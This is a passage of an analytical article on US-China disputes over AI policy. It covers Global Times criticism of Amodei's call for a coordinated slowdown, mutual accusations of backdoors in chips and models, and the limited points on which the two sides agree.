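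State media went further. After Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly supported Amodei, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused all three of trying to protect their market dominance. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and that Anthropic had promised more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business over ten years. One analyst told the paper that the American companies were turning from "racers to rule-setters". The article also quoted David Sacks, who called the proposal regulatory capture.

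Amodei was calling for the leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic's spending does look awkward alongside that call, but a company that stopped alone would lose customers without stopping anyone else. Anthropic would therefore probably keep buying computing power whether or not Amodei was sincere. Global Times quoted only analysts who agreed with it, and did not apply the same suspicion to the Chinese companies that would benefit if Americans kept using their models.

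The Chinese analysts have a stronger objection to the terms Amodei offered. He wanted China to accept limits on the pace of AI development while democratic countries stayed ahead and kept withholding chips, so China would in effect have to agree to remain second. Amodei can reply that he doesn't trust the Chinese government with the lead, but that is unlikely to persuade it.

When American officials considered restrictions on Chinese models in July, Global Times attributed the idea to anxiety about losing a technological monopoly. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the paper that such restrictions would be hard to enforce and that American companies benefit from the models. American startups make the same points.

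Beijing also uses security arguments. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in it. Nvidia denied there were any, and the regulator published no proof. American warnings about backdoors in Chinese models also lack published proof. Both fears are plausible, and both help domestic companies that want the foreign product off the market.

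### Where the two sides agree

Despite their public quarrel, Amodei and Huang both oppose a ban on open-weight models and think companies should face consequences for some kinds of distillation. They disagree mainly about whether to sell older chips to China, which Huang supports and Amodei opposes.

Almost everyone in Washington also says that the US needs better open-weight models of its own. Cotton asked for them in the same letter as his contractor ban, and Nvidia, Microsoft and the startups asked for them too. They disagree about whether American companies should be able to keep using Chinese models in the meantime.

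The governments have found a little common ground. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Global Times accepted that "legitimate safety concerns around AI require global discussion" in the same article that attacked the American executives. Amodei wants China to take part in safety testing.
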